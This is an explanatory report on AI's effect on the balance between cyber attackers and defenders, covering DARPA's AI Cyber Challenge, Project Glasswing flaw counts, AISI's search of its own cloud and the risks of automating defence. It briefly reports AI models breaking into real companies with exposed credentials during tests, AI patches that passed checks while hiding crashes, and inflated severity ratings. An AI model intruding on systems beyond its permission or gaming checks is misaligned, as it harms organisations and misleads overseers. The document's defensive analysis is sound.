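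The strongest AI models are mostly missing from the field data too. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview to only a small number of organisations, and the attackers in the November reports relied on much cheaper models. Apart from the incidents during AI tests, there is hardly any public record of frontier models with safeguards off attacking organisations that had not agreed to it. This gap matters because a defence can hold against one generation of models and fail against the next. If Zero Energy had been a real company whose attackers all had GPT-5.6 Sol and similar budgets, it might have had no successful intrusions until one of them got GPT-6 Astra.

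A record with no known breaches should only slightly raise confidence that a product can resist the best attackers. Suppose these attackers would certainly breach a product if they tried. Each year, there is a 5% chance that one of them tries and, if so, a 50% chance that anyone finds out. The product would have an 88% chance of going five years without a known breach. Someone who initially gave a product a 50% chance of being able to resist such attackers should raise that estimate only to 53% after five years with no known breach.

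Selection bias also weakens the argument that greater capability defeats good controls. Attackers chose the breached companies largely for their weak controls, so even a long list of breaches is little evidence for that claim. Google's log-in study avoids much of this problem by counting failed attempts and separating attackers by type. No comparable public record exists for company networks, and creating one would require firms to disclose the attacks they stopped.

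## Defenders using AI to find and repair flaws

When an attacker and a defender have the same AI model, they can find the same flaws at about the same speed. The attacker then needs a working exploit, while the defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, write a fix, release it and get it installed on every affected machine.

A made-up example shows how AI that is available to both sides can help the attacker more. Suppose the defender takes 40 days to find a flaw, 5 to confirm it, 14 to fix it, 7 to release the fix and 30 to get it installed everywhere, which is 96 days in all. The attacker takes 40 days to find the same flaw and 20 to build an exploit. If they start together, the attacker has 36 days to use the exploit before the last machine is safe. Now suppose AI cuts both the search and exploit-building to one day each. The attacker finishes in 2 days and the defender in 57, so the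 attacker has 55 days to use the exploit, even though the defender is 39 days faster than before.

The defender can close that gap by speeding up the later steps or by starting about two months before the attacker. Counts of newly found flaws get most of the publicity, but they are of little use in judging whether a defender has done either.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is the largest public contest in automatic repair. In the final, in August 2025, seven teams' systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 54 million lines of code. The code came from real open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws.

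DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. (DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the identified flaws, but 43 is 68% of all 63 flaws and 80% of the 54 found.) In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% and patched 25%.

These totals combine all seven teams' results, so they don't show what a defender could expect from one system. Seven systems that each independently found a quarter of the flaws would together find 87%. The real systems used similar methods, so their findings probably overlapped more and their average was probably higher than a quarter, but it could still have been far below 86%.

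Older tools could also find many of the flaws. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) ran a conventional fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of altered inputs until something breaks. Under good laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, 15 of them in challenges that asked the systems to check a recent change to the code. This is encouraging for defenders because a flaw caught in a new change can be fixed before it reaches customers.

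Engineering mattered as much as skill at finding flaws. The systems that finished second and third stopped working partway through the final. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied the standard techniques would have finished in the top three.

AI was less reliable at patching flaws than at finding them. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, using a model from early 2025, proof of each flaw and asked it for a fix. For 53 flaws it produced a patch that passed every automatic check, but human reviewers rejected its work on 20 of them. Some patches hid the crash but left its cause in place. Others blocked one route to the flaw but missed another, or changed what the program did. One patch to an image library, for example, produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Running this agent and a second patching agent cost about $340, and checking the results by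 hand took two person-weeks.

Accuracy also varied widely between the contest systems. Zhang and colleagues put it at 100% for one team, about 80% for two others, and 32% and 23% for two more, whose failures came mostly in bursts on one or two challenges. The team with the perfect record filtered its patches strictly and tested each one with a fuzzer for five minutes before submitting it. Models have improved a lot since 2025, so these error rates are probably out of date. Automatic patch checking may remain difficult for longer, because a test suite covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to test.

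The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25. The systems patched 12 of those 25, or about half, compared with 80% of the planted ones.

According to DARPA, teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. The contest tested only the early part of the defender's job, since nobody had to get the patches accepted by a maintainer, released in a new version or installed.

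### Project Glasswing

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could search their own software for flaws. Anthropic also began searching open-source projects itself. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity, and its team judged the false-alarm rate to be better than that of human testers.

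In October, Anthropic announced that the project had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). This count includes less severe flaws, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier 10,000. It also depends partly on a survey of partners, and outsiders can't check it. The security writer Bruce Schneier had already objected in June to the lack of detail. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the data fishy, pointed out that almost none of the flaws had patches, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them.

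The open-source part of the project is easier to examine, because Anthropic publishes a running count.

| Stage | Flaws, as of 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms had checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws that maintainers had patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 629 |

Maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported to them, across 680 projects. Not all of the reported flaws had been checked first, because some maintainers asked for unchecked reports.

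VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives an even lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since early September. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that 217 counts the entries Anthropic's ledger marks as fixed, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck sells data on vulnerabilities and Anthropic sells the model, so neither is neutral.

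Even by the higher count, the queue is growing. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) gives Anthropic's figure for early September as 421 patches. Over roughly two months, the models flagged nearly 12,000 more possible flaws, while maintainers released about 208 more patches. At that rate, patching the reported flaws still unpatched in November would take more than three years, even if no new reports arrived. Some fixes go out without announcement, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher.

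How fast people can work limits each of these stages. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how fast it can report flaws. Several maintainers asked it to slow down because they needed time to design fixes. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, compared with the 45 minutes in DARPA's contest, though a maintainer has to be sure that the fix is right.

Who owns the code seems to make a large difference to how quickly flaws are fixed. As of May, open-source maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, while business customers of its scanning product had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this is mainly because the businesses were fixing their own code, while the open-source fixes usually depended on volunteers. The two groups of flaws may also have differed in difficulty, and a business can choose to fix the easy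 ones first.

Confirming flaws before reporting them may also help get them fixed. Cornelißen runs a small AI search of open-source software that has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Its average of eight reports per project is close to Anthropic's 7.5, so the number of reports per project does not explain the difference in fix rates. Cornelißen credits confirming every flaw and sending maintainers evidence they can reproduce. The maintainers may also have been more responsive than average, or had longer to act.

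### False alarms and severity

By May, outside reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated as serious. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as valid and agreed that 62.4% were serious. By November, the confirmation rate across all checked findings was 94.2%. That rate covers only the 17% of findings that the outside firms had checked, and a flaw counts as valid even if it duplicates another report or the maintainer declines to fix it.

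Claude has rated flaws as more severe than maintainers have. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings, according to Garrity. Maintainers often know whether an attacker could reach the faulty code. Inflated ratings do practical harm because a maintainer with 50 urgent reports cannot tell which five to read first.

Results were similar for a later batch of reports on curl, a file-transfer library in which Mythos Preview had earlier found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity (24% of the 25 they had judged) and had not yet judged nine. In October the developers began sending low- and medium-severity reports to curl's public bug tracker because so many were arriving.

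A scanner can be right 94% of the time overall and 24% of the time on curl even if it behaves the same way on both. Suppose it catches 80% of the real flaws in any project and also raises five false alarms. In a project with 100 flaws, it makes 85 reports, and 94% of them are correct. In a project with only two flaws left, it makes between six and seven reports on average, and 24% of them are correct. These inputs are invented to match the two rates, and differences in what counts as valid explain part of the real gap. In general, though, as defenders remove flaws, each remaining one takes more human time to confirm, unless the scanner also gets better at rejecting its own mistakes. Justin Cappos, who helped design DARPA's contest, has described many AI bug reports as "a lot of junk", according to NYU's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*.

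### Whether defenders can run out of flaws

Optimists expect the owners of well-maintained software to eventually remove nearly all of its flaws. Their best reason is that a program that doesn't change has a finite number of them. But in the earlier calculation, where two sides searched for the same flaws, this helped the defender only when both sides found almost all of them. Murphy and Stone think the largest technology companies could do this by having teams of AI agents search all the software they depend on before release. Google has already used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, and fixed it before it reached users.

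Mozilla's experience with Firefox can support either side. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 while testing Mythos Preview. That helps defenders, because one owner removed many flaws in a single release and most copies of the browser update themselves. But Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many in version 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. A team that stopped after searching with the earlier model might have believed that few flaws remained. Each new generation of models may therefore find many flaws that the previous one missed, and attackers will have the new models too.

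The Linux kernel is a harder case because of its size. Martin reports that Richard Horne, head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said in November 2026 that the project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. Kernel developers count almost any bug fix that might affect security, so this does not mean there were a thousand ways to take over a machine. The count shows that a large volunteer project can release fixes quickly, but not whether Linux is running out of flaws. A high monthly count could mean either that developers are clearing a fixed stock of flaws or that the stock is enormous.

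Comparing independent searches would give a better estimate. If one search finds n₁ flaws, another finds n₂, and m appear in both, the total is roughly

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two searches find 200 and 150 flaws. If they have 30 in common, the estimated total is 1,000, and about 680 remain to be found. If they have 120 in common, the estimated total is 250, and about 20 remain. Two searches with the same model would tend to find the same easy flaws, which would make the total look smaller than it is, so the searches should use different models or methods.

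Anthropic's ledger listed two duplicates in September and more than 1,650 in November. The increase could mean that other people are finding the same flaws, as VulnCheck argues, or only that Anthropic updated its records in bulk. Nobody can use the figure to estimate how many flaws remain without knowing who else searched and how hard.

AI-written patches can also introduce new security flaws, according to research by 1Password and Veracode cited by The Hacker News. One way to reduce flaws faster is to remove many with one change. In DARPA's contest, a single function in a networking program contained five versions of the same memory error. Some systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together, including ones they had not managed to trigger. Memory-safe languages prevent memory errors on a far larger scale, and AI-written proofs could do the same for other kinds of flaw. TNW (2026)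 reports that Anthropic's $35 million fund for open-source security will pay for designs that prevent whole classes of attack, as well as for patches.

### A search of one organisation's own cloud

A software maker can fix flaws in its product for every customer, but not mistakes in how each customer has set it up. AISI spent two weeks using several frontier models to look for such mistakes in a test copy of its cloud research platform. The copy had the same defences as the live system but no real data. AISI assumed an attacker who already had an ordinary researcher's access.

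AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that AI models found critical flaws, including a mistake that allowed one user to impersonate another. One model found a five-step route to other users' work and data for less than £150. The paper says routine review would have been unlikely to uncover this route. AI use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

The engineers tried three methods. Asking a coding agent to review the source code took little effort to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws, but it ended up needing the most human time. Many of the reports described flaws that were not exploitable or risks that another control already covered, and only the most experienced engineers could sort them. The other two methods, letting an agent attack the test system and having a security researcher guide one, took more preparation but gave clearer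 results, because an attack that works needs little further confirmation.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. More advanced monitoring, which scanned the cloud and ran a small sensor on each machine, flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to take on other users' credentials and unexpected network traffic. AISI does not report how quickly these alerts came or whether anyone could have stopped the attack in time.

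A real intruder with equal capability, the same foothold and £150 could have found the same route. AISI found it first because it looked for it, and could close it without waiting for a supplier. The British government has had a similar result on a larger scale. Martin reports that a four-week trial called Project DROMOS grew into a search of live government systems and found hundreds of possible problems, some of them critical.

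### Acting on live systems

Dave Chismon, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer for architecture, gives two reasons why defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers. An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit runs or the malware makes contact, but a defender's agent often gets none. The defender's agent also acts on systems that people are using, so a faulty patch or firewall rule can cause the same disruption as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

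The arithmetic supports Chismon. If an agent is right 95% of the time, a company that lets it make 200 changes a month should expect ten bad ones, any one of which might stop the business. An attacker whose agent is right only 5% of the time can expect ten successes from 200 attempts and can ignore the failures.

Some patches in DARPA's contest passed every test but were still wrong, and an AI defender locked itself out of a simulated company network. Both results also fit the argument. According to TNW, a person must approve every patch in Anthropic's scanning product.

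However, the argument applies much more strongly to some defensive work than to others. An agent that searches code, or attacks a test copy as AISI's did, cannot take down the live system. Martin reports that Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses and judging each automatic action by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. By these standards, a defender could reasonably automate locking one laptop for an hour but not rewriting a hospital's firewall rules.

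Chismon's own agency is more hopeful about the long run. In its 2026 annual report, it predicts that defenders will keep the "structural advantage" because they control the environment and can monitor it, change it and decide what counts as normal behaviour. But it says they will benefit only with investment and clear direction. This is compatible with Chismon's view, because a defender who controls a network has better options than an attacker but may still be unable to let an AI use them safely.

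### Organisations that install late

Released fixes protect only the machines that get them. Murphy and Stone distinguish leading-edge organisations, which spend heavily on security and can change quickly, from "trailing-edge" ones, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They think most companies are closer to trailing-edge. Besides the British survey's figure for prompt updates, they cite figures of 40% for using two-factor log-ins and 19% for giving staff any security training in the past year.

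This neglect may have been a reasonable risk while skilled attackers were scarce, and many firms spent little on security until after they had been attacked. Murphy and Stone argue that the risk is no longer reasonable because AI makes attacks cheaper and helps attackers build exploits sooner. A company that installs fixes as quickly as the fastest companies do today may therefore still be too slow.

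More patches could even make things worse for these companies for a while, because a published patch shows attackers where to find a flaw that was already there. If a supplier goes from 10 security fixes a month to 50 and a customer takes six weeks to install each one, the customer has about 70 publicly known, unrepaired flaws at any time instead of 14.

Even state-linked attackers often use flaws that already have patches. Horne blamed "doing tech on the cheap", including using equipment that its maker no longer supports and may never patch. Patching also doesn't stop attackers from using stolen passwords. Better code from the software maker would not have stopped the test models that used exposed credentials to enter real companies.

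Murphy and Stone's argument has some weak points. Many small firms now rent software that the supplier updates for them. Martin reports that in early November officials had still not seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly found flaws. But on 24 November the National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses, which is closer to what Murphy and Stone predicted.

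### Giving defenders offensive agents

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that defenders need AI agents that can attack. Safeguards on commercial models do not stop a criminal from using an openly available model with its refusals removed. Such an attacker can try thousands of targets and profit from a few successes. Defenders who only scan for flaws learn what might be wrong, but not which flaws an attacker would combine or exploit first.

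AISI's cloud search is good evidence for that last point, since the attacking agents produced more useful results than the source code review. The Glasswing backlog is another reason to want a better way of choosing what to fix. Of 442 published vulnerabilities that VulnCheck credits to Anthropic, attackers are known to have used only two. The other 440 are not necessarily harmless, because many had patches before they became public and some attacks go unnoticed. But a maintainer with time for only ten fixes would gain a lot from knowing which vulnerabilities an attacker could use.

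The main objection is that an offensive agent is dangerous to everyone if it leaks or attacks systems it wasn't meant to, as the test models did when they broke into real companies. Zhuo and colleagues propose confining such agents to audited cyber ranges and using what they learn to train agents that can only defend. This would reduce the risk but lose some of the benefit. The mistake in AISI's cloud was specific to that system, so an agent confined to a standard range would never have encountered it. A test copy of the defender's own system, with no real data, is a sensible compromise for organisations that can afford to build one.

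Developers have begun to offer something similar by vetting users. The Hacker News describes an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in which safeguards blocked all 50 attack tasks for ordinary users. Anthropic's access tier for defensive work still blocked 46. The tier for authorised red teams blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as with no safeguards. A defender therefore needs the red-team tier to test a system as an attacker would, and small organisations may find it hard to qualify.

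### Conditions that favour each side

When attackers and defenders have equally capable models, the outcome still depends on the steps after a flaw is found, and these vary greatly with who owns the system and how quickly they can change it. Early access can help defenders if they use the time to finish repairs. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes adding about 150 organisations in June. Each has a head start only on the flaws it fixes before attackers get a similar model. The row on automatic updates has the weakest support because it relies on evidence of the delay that such updates would remove, not on a direct comparison.

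| Condition | Favours | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| One owner controls the code | Defence | Businesses fixing their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, while open-source maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious ones (Anthropic) |
| Updates install automatically | Defence | Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks (Murphy and Stone) |
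| One change removes a whole class of flaw | Defence | Some AI systems fixed five copies of a memory error together, including copies they could not trigger (Zhang and colleagues) |
| Defenders get strong models first | Defence | Glasswing partners found over 10,000 serious flaws in a month, before similar models were widely available (Anthropic) |
| Equipment is too old for patches | Offence | Horne names unsupported systems as a cause of widespread weakness (Martin) |
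| Security depends on local configuration | Offence, unless the owner searches first | A model found a five-step route through AISI's cloud for under £150 (AISI) |
| Attackers have stolen credentials | Offence | AI models entered real systems with exposed credentials, which no software patch would have prevented (Martin) |
| Customers install fixes slowly | Offence | State-linked attackers often used flaws that already had patches (Martin) |
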